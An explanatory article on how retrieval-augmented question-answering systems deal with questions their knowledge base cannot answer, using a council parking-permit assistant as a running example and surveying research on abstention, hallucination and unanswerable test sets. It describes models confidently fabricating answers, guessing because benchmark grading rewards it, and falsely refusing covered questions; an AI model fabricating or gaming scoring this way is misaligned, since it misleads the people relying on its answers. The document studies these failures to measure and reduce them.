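# How question-answering systems built on language models handle out-of-scope questions: abstention and fabrication

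## What is an out-of-scope question, and what can a system do with one?

A question-answering system takes a question and returns an answer, both in ordinary language. Many organisations now build such systems on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and want the answers to come only from a fixed set of documents, such as a company's manuals or a ministry's web pages. That set is the system's knowledge base. An out-of-scope question is one whose answer is not in the knowledge base. Users routinely ask such questions because they cannot see what the documents cover.

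A language model calculates how probable each possible next token is in a given text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building a reply one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on an enormous quantity of text. Training leaves a good deal of factual information in the parameters. Whatever a model can state from training alone, without a document to draw on, is its parametric knowledge. For example, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the words "The Sun" to a model with no access to documents, and it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

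Parametric knowledge has drawbacks for an official service. It stops at the date of the training text, its individual facts are hard to correct, and it comes without a source.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis and colleagues' remedy was to pair a model with a search engine over 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. The model received the best-matching passages along with each question before writing its answer. They called this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it is now the usual way to make a model answer from documents. Governments use it too. America.gov, the US government's new chatbot, draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026).

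Suppose a council runs an assistant that answers questions about residents' parking permits. Its knowledge base is a few dozen web pages on who may apply, which streets belong to which zone, how to renew, and what a permit costs. The listed price is £90 a year for a household's first car and £150 for a second, with no discounts. The council also refunds unused months when a permit holder moves away, but that rule is in a fee schedule that nobody loaded into the knowledge base. A resident asks, "I'm moving away in June. Do I get money back for the rest of my permit?"

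The UK government sets out the standard workflow in its guidance *AI Insights*, last updated in December 2025. Reduced to its essentials and applied to the resident's question, it runs like this:

1. Before any question arrives, software cuts the council's pages into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. The embeddings go into a database.
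2. When the question comes in, the software computes an embedding for it as well, finds the passages nearest to it and keeps the best few.
3. The software assembles a prompt from the council's standing instructions (for instance, to answer only from the passages and to admit it when they lack the answer), the passages themselves and the resident's question.
4. The model continues that text, and the continuation is the reply.

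The problem starts in step 2, where the search ranks passages by how close they are to the question. Some passage is always the closest, so unless the designers set a minimum score, the refund question will bring back the pages on prices and renewals, and perhaps one on changing address. These pages look relevant, but none of them contains the refund rule.

Step 3 also doesn't prevent the model from using its parametric knowledge. The instruction to use only the passages is part of the input text, so it changes the probabilities of the model's outputs but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, their original system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. They counted this as an advantage, and for general-knowledge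 questions it is one. But the UK guidance warns that a model may still fabricate details to produce a coherent response when the search returns incomplete or contradictory sources.

Some designers therefore add a scope gate, a step that checks whether a question is within the service's remit before the system answers it. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built one into an assistant for the public services on Portugal's gov.pt portal. Their software first retrieves up to ten page or section titles and uses the model to check whether the question fits any of them. If it does, the model receives up to three full documents and writes an answer. Otherwise, the model generates a reply stating that the question is outside the system's area and suggesting that the user rephrase it.

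### Kinds of question that a system cannot simply answer

A gate like that works best on off-topic questions, which are about subjects the service does not deal with at all. "When does the swimming pool open on Sunday?" is off-topic for the parking assistant, even though the same council runs the pool. Branco and colleagues tested their system with questions about a football match and a recipe for codfish. Real off-topic questions tend to be more reasonable. For example, citizens may not know which level of government provides a service. Cruz Degante (2026), in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, examined 380 queries to a live assistant run by the Mexican state of Tlaxcala and found that 12.63% were about federal or municipal services that the state does not provide.

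The refund question is harder. It is a borderline question, because it is about the service's subject and only the answer is missing. The passages that the search finds will share most of its vocabulary. Branco and colleagues' examples of borderline questions include how to book a vet through the national health service and how to claim back the cost of a tarot consultation. There is some evidence that off-topic questions are the smaller part of the problem. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), experts reviewed 573 questions that apps' privacy policies could not answer and judged only 16.9% of them completely out of scope, such as whether an app would take up much space.

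Both of the Portuguese borderline examples also rest on a doubtful assumption. A question with a false premise can still have a good answer. Suppose a resident asks the parking assistant how to claim the pensioners' discount, which doesn't exist. The knowledge base includes a line saying there is no such discount, so the system can answer by correcting the mistake. If the council deleted that line from its pages, the same question would become borderline. *CREPE* (2022) argues that questions with false presuppositions, which earlier work had classed as unanswerable, deserve a correction. It found such presuppositions in 25% of the online forum questions it studied.

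"How much is a permit?" is underspecified, because the price depends on whether the household already has one. It is not strictly out of scope, since both prices are in the knowledge base, and the assistant could ask which applies or quote both. With other underspecified questions, a guess can do real damage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that models should not answer outright, includes the case of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) describes a legal assistant that receives the question "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" It finds the correct clause and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years' service. The reply states the rule as the document does, but the "yes" is wrong because the user has worked there for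 only fourteen months.

Finally, a resident may ask, "Has my renewal gone through?" The answer is in the council's permit records, so adding guidance to the knowledge base will not supply it. The assistant needs either a secure connection to those records or somewhere to send the resident.

Some researchers list more kinds of out-of-scope question. Kirichenko and colleagues add questions with no agreed answer, questions that depend on personal viewpoint, and stale questions, which concern things that have changed since the model was trained. They note that their categories overlap. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, include nonsense and requests for something the system cannot produce, such as a photograph from a text-only assistant. Their scheme is useful because the acceptable response depends on what is wrong with the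 request. If the request is underspecified, they accept a refusal, a clarifying question or a reply that covers several possibilities. If it asks for a photograph, they accept only a statement that the system cannot supply one.

### What the system can do with the refund question

For the resident who is moving in June, the plausible replies look like this:

| Response | What the resident might read |
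|---|---|
| Clean abstention | "I don't have information about refunds." |
| Abstention with a referral | "I don't have information about refunds. Please ask the parking office, which handles permit payments." |
| Clarifying question | "Which zone is your permit for?" |
| Hedge | "The permit pages don't mention refunds, but councils usually pay back full unused months." |
| True answer from parametric knowledge | "Yes. The council refunds each full month left on your permit." |
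| Fabrication | "Yes. The council refunds unused months, less a £25 administration fee." |

In an abstention, the system declines to answer because it lacks the information. If a resident asks about refunds and the system refers them elsewhere, the referral doesn't answer the question, but it gives the resident a next step.

The clarifying question is a poor choice here because the resident can't supply the refund rule. As Baidya explains, missing information is recoverable only when the user can supply it, like the length of someone's employment. Whatever zone the resident names, the assistant will be no closer to an answer. Even when clarification is appropriate, users may drop out. In Tlaxcala, Cruz Degante found that 16 of 30 users who received a clarifying menu went no further.

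A hedged answer acknowledges that the system lacks the requested information, then gives related or tentative information. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), calls this partial abstention. It is awkward to classify because the added information can be helpful or harmful. For example, a resident who reads that councils usually refund unused months may well budget for the money.

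The last two rows are both unsupported answers, meaning substantive answers that the knowledge base does not support. A fabrication is an unsupported answer that is also false or invented, like the one with the invented £25 fee. The model could have produced the true answer if the council's schedule of fees was on the open web when developers gathered the training text. It could have produced the false one from a vague resemblance to other councils' rules, or by stretching a retrieved passage about something else, such as refunds on visitor vouchers. The resident sees two equally confident sentences and cannot tell which is true.

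The council's own staff are only somewhat better placed to check an answer. They can find out whether it is unsupported by reading the knowledge base, but to find out whether it is a fabrication, they need to know the actual rule, which is not in the knowledge base because the question is out of scope.

### Why a true answer can still be the wrong one to give

The true reply in the table is the best of the six for the resident, and a general-purpose chatbot would plainly be right to give it. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025), a study by Singapore's government technology agency and the National University of Singapore, nevertheless discourages such answers in high-stakes services, because nobody understands where a given model's parametric knowledge ends. In a demonstration of the study's test software, a model is asked which Apollo mission lasted longest. The context contains several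 facts about space missions but not that one, and the model correctly answers Apollo 17. A model that does this for the Moon landings will do the same for permit refunds, where its training text may have been thin, out of date or about another town.

So the objection is to the habit more than to any single answer. Cruz Degante also points out that Mexican law makes authorities liable for misinforming citizens about fees and requirements. An official who gets a complaint can trace a supported answer to its source page and correct that page, but an answer from the model's parameters has no source page.

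How much this matters depends on how often a system's unsupported answers are true. If nearly all of them were, withholding them would harm residents more than it helped. But a council would have to measure how often they are true for its own subject before relying on that figure. Supported answers can also be false. If the price rose last month and nobody updated the page, the assistant will quote the old price, and the page will support it.

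### Two ways to be wrong

Leaving aside the mixed cases, a system either answers or declines, and the knowledge base either holds the answer or does not. That gives four outcomes:

| | The system answers | The system declines |
|---|---|---|
| **The knowledge base holds the answer** | Intended outcome, if the answer is correct | False refusal |
| **The knowledge base lacks the answer** | Unsupported answer | Intended outcome: abstention |

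The two errors are the unsupported answer and the false refusal. The council has published the price of a first permit, so if the assistant declines to state it, that is a false refusal, even if it declines because the search missed the right page. The model may have responded correctly given the passages it received, but the resident still doesn't get the answer.

Wen and colleagues use a version of this table that puts correct and incorrect answers in separate cells in the top row. In the bottom row, where the system should have abstained, they count any answer as an error, so the true reply about refunds and the invented £25 fee go in the same cell.

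A system can easily avoid either error if the other does not matter. Cruz Degante compared several designs on 130 questions that Tlaxcala's catalogue covered and 70 that it did not. A version with no means of abstaining refused none of the covered questions but answered all 70 of the others. A version with a simple cut-off on the search score answered only 6 of those 70 but refused 38 of the 130 covered questions.

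### Abstention and refusal

Safety refusals also need to stay out of these counts. If someone asks the parking assistant how to forge a permit, it should decline even if its documents describe the permit's security features in detail. Wen and colleagues use the word abstention both for this and for declining because of a lack of information. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, where the model has no sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Their experiments on three families of models support the distinction, but when they suppressed abstention inside the models, the models also began to answer harmful requests that they would otherwise have declined.

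It can be hard to tell whether a system declined a question because it lacked the information or because the request was harmful. Peng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a Disney chatbot how to commit a financial crime. The chatbot will probably decline because its documents contain nothing on the subject. A tester who records this as evidence of good safety training would be mistaken.

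## Why does a model make up an answer instead of saying it does not know?

The council told its parking assistant to say when the passages don't contain an answer, but the assistant may still make up a £25 refund fee. Researchers have proposed several causes. Some are based on mathematical arguments about training, and others on experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal activity, or the documents in its prompt, and observed how the answers changed.

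### Training on text produces guesses

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a vast body of text, which yields a base model that continues text plausibly. In post-training, they adjust the base model to behave as an assistant, often by rewarding the responses they prefer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both stages encourage made-up answers. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

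Birthdays are hard for a model to predict because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities in the text, but it can't infer Kalai's birthday from a million other people's. Most of the many sentences about birthdays in the training text include a date, so a model fitted to that text will supply one too.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements from the training text and half of random false ones. They use the base model to sort the two, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

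error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. So a base model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will also generate false birthdays.

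For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a guide to how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A council's refund rule is probably a fact of this sort, since it may be on one web page or none.

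None of this makes fabrication inevitable in a system that people use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and output "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer. "I don't know" would presumably be a mismatch too, so the proof has little bearing on whether a model can learn to abstain.

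### When guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. Its expected score from guessing is

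p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and its score from abstaining is 0. Guessing therefore wins whenever p is above zero, even for a random birthday, where p is 1/365. Over a whole test this adds up. Take two models that each have the right answer to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 3 of them right and scores 73, so it ranks higher despite 27 false answers.

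A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, telling the model what it is, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than t(1 − p). The term pt cancels from both sides, which leaves p > t. To get the best score, a model should now guess only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

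With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.) The expected score from guessing is then p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3:

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected points with no penalty | Expected points with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
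| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks score abstention and found that nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications. Specialised hallucination tests often do penalise errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the main leaderboards. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model still gains by guessing when the search doesn't find the answer, as with the parking assistant and the refund question.

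The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model should do to maximise its score. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The argument explains how real models behave only if developers train on similar grading or keep the versions that do best on the benchmarks. That is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment showing that a change in grading reduces fabrication. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. So post-training can damage a model's calibration, but the charts don't show that benchmark scores are the reason.

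A rival explanation is that models learn to fabricate during post-training, which often relies on human raters or on a reward model that imitates them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that raters prefer responses that agree with them. This could lead a model to go along with the resident who asks how to claim a pensioners' discount that doesn't exist. If the raters are the main problem, new benchmark rules would do little to reduce fabrication.

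A more basic difficulty with the argument about grading is that many models abstain, often a great deal. A model that purely maximised its score under ordinary grading never would. Post-training must therefore also include some pressure to abstain, and we can't predict from that argument which pressure will be stronger on a given question.

The proposed penalty would also only partly solve the council's problem, because the threshold concerns the chance that an answer is true. A model that was 95% sure of the refund rule from what it learned in training would be right to answer under the 0.75 threshold, but its answer would still be unsupported.

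### A default to decline, and what turns it off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it abstains. The researchers searched for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found a pathway, active by default, that leads the model to say it has too little information to answer. When a question is about someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress this pathway, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not activate those features, so the model declines to name his sport.

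To test this explanation, the researchers asked the same question about Batkin while artificially activating the "known answer" features. The model then replied, quite consistently, that he plays chess. Since only the internal activity had changed, this is good causal evidence that these features help determine whether the model declines to answer.

The same failure can occur without interference. If the model recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the default refusal to answer, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write.

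Ferrando and colleagues (2025) independently found something similar in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They identified directions in a model's internal activity that mark whether it recognises an entity. Pushing the activity along these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent attributes for ones it didn't. They found the directions using a base model, but these also affected refusals in the chat version. They take this as a sign that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

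Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short and simple prompts. Its published examples of this pathway are also questions about people, with no documents attached. The parking assistant's prompt is full of familiar-looking material on permits, zones and prices, and that familiarity may suppress the default in the way a famous name does. These experiments did not test that possibility.

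### Confidence in an answer doesn't reveal whether the question has one

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows why many bad answers may still get through when a system tries to catch fabrications by withholding any answer in which the model's confidence is below some cut-off. Software can work out this confidence from the probabilities of the tokens the model chose.

The study gave five fairly small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, up to 300 questions each from the SelfAware benchmark. Half the questions were unanswerable, meaning they had no definite answer. For each question, Wagner recorded the model's confidence in its answer. He also recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, which is the set of numbers it had computed internally before writing anything. He then trained simple classifiers on these two signals, some to separate correct answers from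 wrong ones and others to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Each score below is the chance that a classifier puts a random pair in the right order, for instance by ranking an answerable question above an unanswerable one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Each range covers the five models.

| Signal | Correct or wrong answer? | Answerable or unanswerable question? |
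|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The models' confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was correct, but it was hardly better than chance at identifying unanswerable questions. The hidden state distinguished these from answerable questions almost perfectly. At first sight, the models had nearly all the information they needed to abstain but didn't use it.

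Wagner shows that this reading is too strong. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are worded differently from its answerable ones, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.87. So he repeated the test on 1,000 of CREPE's forum questions, half of them with false presuppositions. On these, the words-only classifier scored 0.59, confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, and the hidden-state classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73. The hidden state does seem to contain a moderate signal that confidence misses.

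Asking the model to check the question worked poorly in one test. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound premises. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions, and it once denied that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made the models challenge more questions without making them much better at telling which premises were false.

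Results improved when Wagner used the hidden-state signal to choose when to give that instruction. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Wagner also set up a system that answered only when confidence and the hidden-state signal were both high enough. He required it to answer no more than 15% of unanswerable questions and to let through no more than half of the model's wrong answers. On Llama, it kept 75% of the correct answers, while a system that met the same limits using confidence alone kept 31%. The final test contained only 16 correct answers, so this gap is a difference of seven answers, 12 against 5.

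It is unclear how far these findings apply to a service that answers from documents. The refund question has a definite answer, so a signal for "no answer exists" might not respond to it. Wagner also measured these signals without altering them, so his study does not show that they cause a model to answer or abstain.

A forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B clearly represents internally whether a question is answerable, but that this representation is separate from its tendency to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that internal confidence does influence abstention, through more than one signal. It distinguishes a component tied to producing the answer from one tied to the confidence the model reports in words. The two were only weakly to moderately correlated, at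 about 0.3 to 0.4. The reported confidence was less accurate, but it still helped predict when the model would abstain.

### Retrieved passages can encourage an answer

Early evidence suggested that retrieval makes abstention harder, even though it should help by letting the model compare the question with the retrieved passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied questions from three collections, FreshQA, HotpotQA and Musique. It defined a context, meaning the passages supplied with a question, as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible and definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled each case, and it was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had also labelled.

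The models of the day abstained less often once they had passages to work from:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence, but these figures can't establish that. Some of the drop in abstention is expected, because the retrieved passages often contained the answer and the model no longer had a reason to decline. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without documents is also suspicious. It had presumably learned the answers to some of these questions in training, so something about that test may have led it to decline everything.

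When the context was insufficient, the models generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially when a question required them to combine several facts. They still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Some of these correct answers came from parametric knowledge and some from luck, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest. The questions were mostly general knowledge, so the rate of correct answers may not carry over to questions about parking rules.

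A later study, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect on abstention more cleanly by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Half of its 1,188 questions were unanswerable. Some of these asked about unknown facts, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others had false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were underspecified ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched each kind with answerable questions of similar length and meaning. They tested nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia.

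With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while their rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. Much of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates for the other eight models fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though Kimi-K2's improved slightly. Access to search can therefore reduce abstention, but the effect was small for most of these models.

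More searching tended to reduce abstention. When the researchers raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but its abstention on unanswerable ones kept declining. More reasoning also reduced abstention slightly. The source mattered a little too. Six of the models abstained correctly on 50.2% of unanswerable questions with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, 46.5% with the open web, and 50.1% with a much noisier collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model detect that there is nothing to find, whereas the web returns mixed signals. If they are right, passages that look relevant are the most likely to mislead, and searches on borderline questions tend to return such passages.

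Earlier turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Xie and colleagues kept the final question the same and changed what came before it. The model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. When the earlier questions were also unanswerable, it abstained about as often as before, or slightly more often. A resident who has just had good answers about zones and prices may be more likely to get a made-up answer about refunds.

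The content of the retrieved documents showed the strongest association with abstention. Xie and colleagues used a model to sort the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for instance by stating that something is uncertain. The six models correctly abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every sorted document seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when every one indicated that there was no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer, probably because people mostly write down what they know. For example, a council's page on permit prices is unlikely to include a note that the refund rule is missing.

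These percentages come from sorting questions after the fact, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a false premise that many writers have debunked may be easy to spot without any documents. Xie and colleagues also tried adding ten artificial documents for each question, all indicating that it had no answer. Correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the search may have ranked the new documents too low, or that ordinary passages outnumbered them.

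## How is a test set of unanswerable questions built?

To measure how often a system abstains, testers need questions that its knowledge base doesn't answer. These are harder to obtain than answerable questions, because one passage is enough to show that a question can be answered, while showing that it can't requires checking every passage. If testers miss a passage that contains the answer, they will penalise the system for answering correctly. The questions should also resemble ones the system can answer, since a parking assistant that declines to discuss swimming pools may still invent a fee when asked about refunds.

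### Questions written by people

The best-known early set is SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and mixed them with answerable ones from an older collection. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A crowdworker asked for the name of the treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

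When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave the decoy about half the time. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions were harder than ones made by simple rules, such as swapping a name or number in an answerable question. The best system scored 67.6 out of 100 on this dataset, but at least 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from such automatic methods.

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 7 were answerable. The workers also had to check only that one paragraph lacked the answer. That was enough for the systems of 2018, which received a single paragraph, but a RAG system searches a whole knowledge base and may find the answer elsewhere. Some testers still write small sets by hand, as Branco and colleagues did for the Portuguese assistant, but each new knowledge base needs new questions.

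### Removing the answer from the knowledge base

Foo and colleagues start from questions that the knowledge base does answer, and then take the answer away. This is a leave-one-out test. Their software, KnowOrNot, works like this:

1. It splits the source documents into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into atomic facts, which are self-contained statements of a single point. "A permit costs £90 and residents can renew it online" would become two facts.
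2. A model writes one question and one answer from each fact. Its instructions call for a single verifiable answer and rule out matters of opinion.
3. A keyword filter drops pairs whose words are too similar to those of other pairs. It scores them with TF-IDF, a method that gives a word more weight if it is common in one text and rare in the rest. By default, the filter removes pairs that score in the lowest 30% of the range between the least and most distinctive pair.
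4. A second filter compares embeddings. It goes through the pairs one at a time and keeps a pair only if it is far enough in meaning from every pair already kept. The default minimum is a cosine distance of 0.3, where 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.
5. The surviving pairs become the test knowledge base. The software removes one pair and asks the model its question, supplying either all the other pairs or the five that best match. It repeats this for every pair.

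The filters are there to make the facts independent of one another. If F_i is the fact behind question i, and A_i is the correct answer, Foo and colleagues want

P(A_i | F_i) ≈ 1, and P(A_i | F_j) ≈ 0 for every j ≠ i

The first part means that a model will almost certainly answer correctly when it has the right fact, and the second means that no other fact reveals the answer. Foo and colleagues conclude that once the software removes pair i, the model can't get the answer from the remaining context and should abstain.

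A big advantage of this method is that the removed pair contains the correct answer. If the model fails to abstain, testers can compare its reply with that answer to distinguish fabrications from unsupported answers that happen to be true, without researching the answers by hand. KnowOrNot can also have a model make up questions on the same general topic, a common practice, but Foo and colleagues consider it meaningless to score abstention on these because there are no known answers to check against.

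Passing the filters does not guarantee that the condition holds, because the filters measure how similar two pairs are, not whether one gives away the other's answer. The condition also covers other facts only one at a time, while the model receives several at once.

### A worked example with five parking entries

Suppose the council's knowledge base has only these five entries, and a tester removes each in turn:

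| Entry | Question | Answer | Do the other four entries give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When can a resident renew a permit? | From 28 days before it expires | No |
| 2 | How much is a permit for a household's first car? | £90 a year | Yes, entry 4 states it |
| 3 | How much is a permit for a household's second car? | £150 a year | Yes, by subtracting entry 2 from entry 5 |
| 4 | Do pensioners get a discount? | No, they also pay £90 for a first car | No |
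| 5 | What does a household with two cars pay in total? | £240 a year | Yes, by adding entries 2 and 3 |

The test works when entry 1 is removed, because the model then receives four entries about prices and should abstain. If it answers that residents can renew from 14 days before expiry, the tester can check the removed entry and record a fabrication.

It fails for entry 2, because the answer about pensioners reveals the price of a first permit. A model that replies "£90" has done what the council wants, but the scoring will count this as a failure to abstain.

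Entry 3 fails less obviously. It satisfies the condition because no other entry gives the answer by itself, but a model can work out that £240 minus £90 is £150. One of the prompts that Foo and colleagues tested allows the model to combine directly related facts, so a model could follow that prompt perfectly and still lose a mark.

The filters might not catch either problem. The questions in entries 2 and 3 differ by one word, so a filter would probably drop one of the entries, even though neither answers the other's question. Entry 4 looks like a question about pensioners, and a filter might well keep it. Dropping entry 3 would also make the test easier, because £150 is the most likely wrong answer when entry 2 is missing. Real knowledge bases contain many entries this similar, so a strict filter may produce a test that overstates how well the system performs.

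A more direct safeguard is to ask a person or another model whether the remaining entries answer the question. Here, the tester could fix everything by shortening entry 4 to "No" and deleting entry 5.

Other researchers make questions unanswerable by removing the answer or its source. The ArcticAbstain benchmark takes the correct option out of multiple-choice questions, and some studies delete whole articles from a search index.

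### The four PolicyBench sets

Foo and colleagues used KnowOrNot to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions on Singapore government policy:

| Domain | Source | Questions | Rules | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration services | Official FAQ on visas, residency and citizenship | 135 | Complex | General |
| Pension system | Official FAQ on retirement accounts | 112 | Simple | Niche |
| Health insurance | Booklet on the national insurance scheme | 29 | Complex | Niche |
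| Driver education | Handbook of basic traffic rules | 55 | Simple | General |

They chose one domain for each combination of complexity and audience because they expected both to affect how much a model relies on its parametric knowledge. But with only one source per combination, a difference in results between health insurance and driving could have many causes besides complexity and audience. The health set is also so small that one question changes its abstention rate by more than three percentage points.

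The immigration and pension questions, which make up three quarters of PolicyBench, came straight from the official FAQs, without the step of splitting text into atomic facts. They benefit from the agency's own wording, but one FAQ answer can contain several facts, which makes leaks more likely. The pension FAQ was so repetitive that Foo and colleagues raised both filter thresholds to 0.4. They don't report checking whether the remaining pairs could answer each removed question.

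PolicyBench is a better test of how a model reacts to a missing fact than of how a particular department's chatbot would perform, because its knowledge base consists of short question-and-answer pairs, while a real service might search long web pages. Its gaps are also artificial, since an agency thought each test question worth answering, whereas real gaps tend to be on topics nobody thought to write about. The set is still in use in GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, which tests models on the same 331 pairs with a prompt that requires either a citation or "I don't know".

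### Questions made from false claims

A different approach leaves the knowledge base intact and generates new questions that it should be unable to answer. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024), in *ELOQ*, do this by deliberately making a model hallucinate. Applied to the council's page on permits, their procedure would go as follows:

1. A model lists the main claims on the page, such as the price of a first permit and the rule on renewals.
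2. The software divides the claims into three groups, hides one group and asks the model to guess what the hidden claims were. The model sees the remaining claims but not the page. It might guess that residents can renew at a library.
3. The guesses replace the originals, and the software hides the next group. After three rounds of this, the list has drifted well away from the page.
4. The model removes any guess that the page or the original claims support.
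5. It turns each remaining guess into a question, such as "Which libraries accept applications to renew a resident's parking permit in person on weekdays?"
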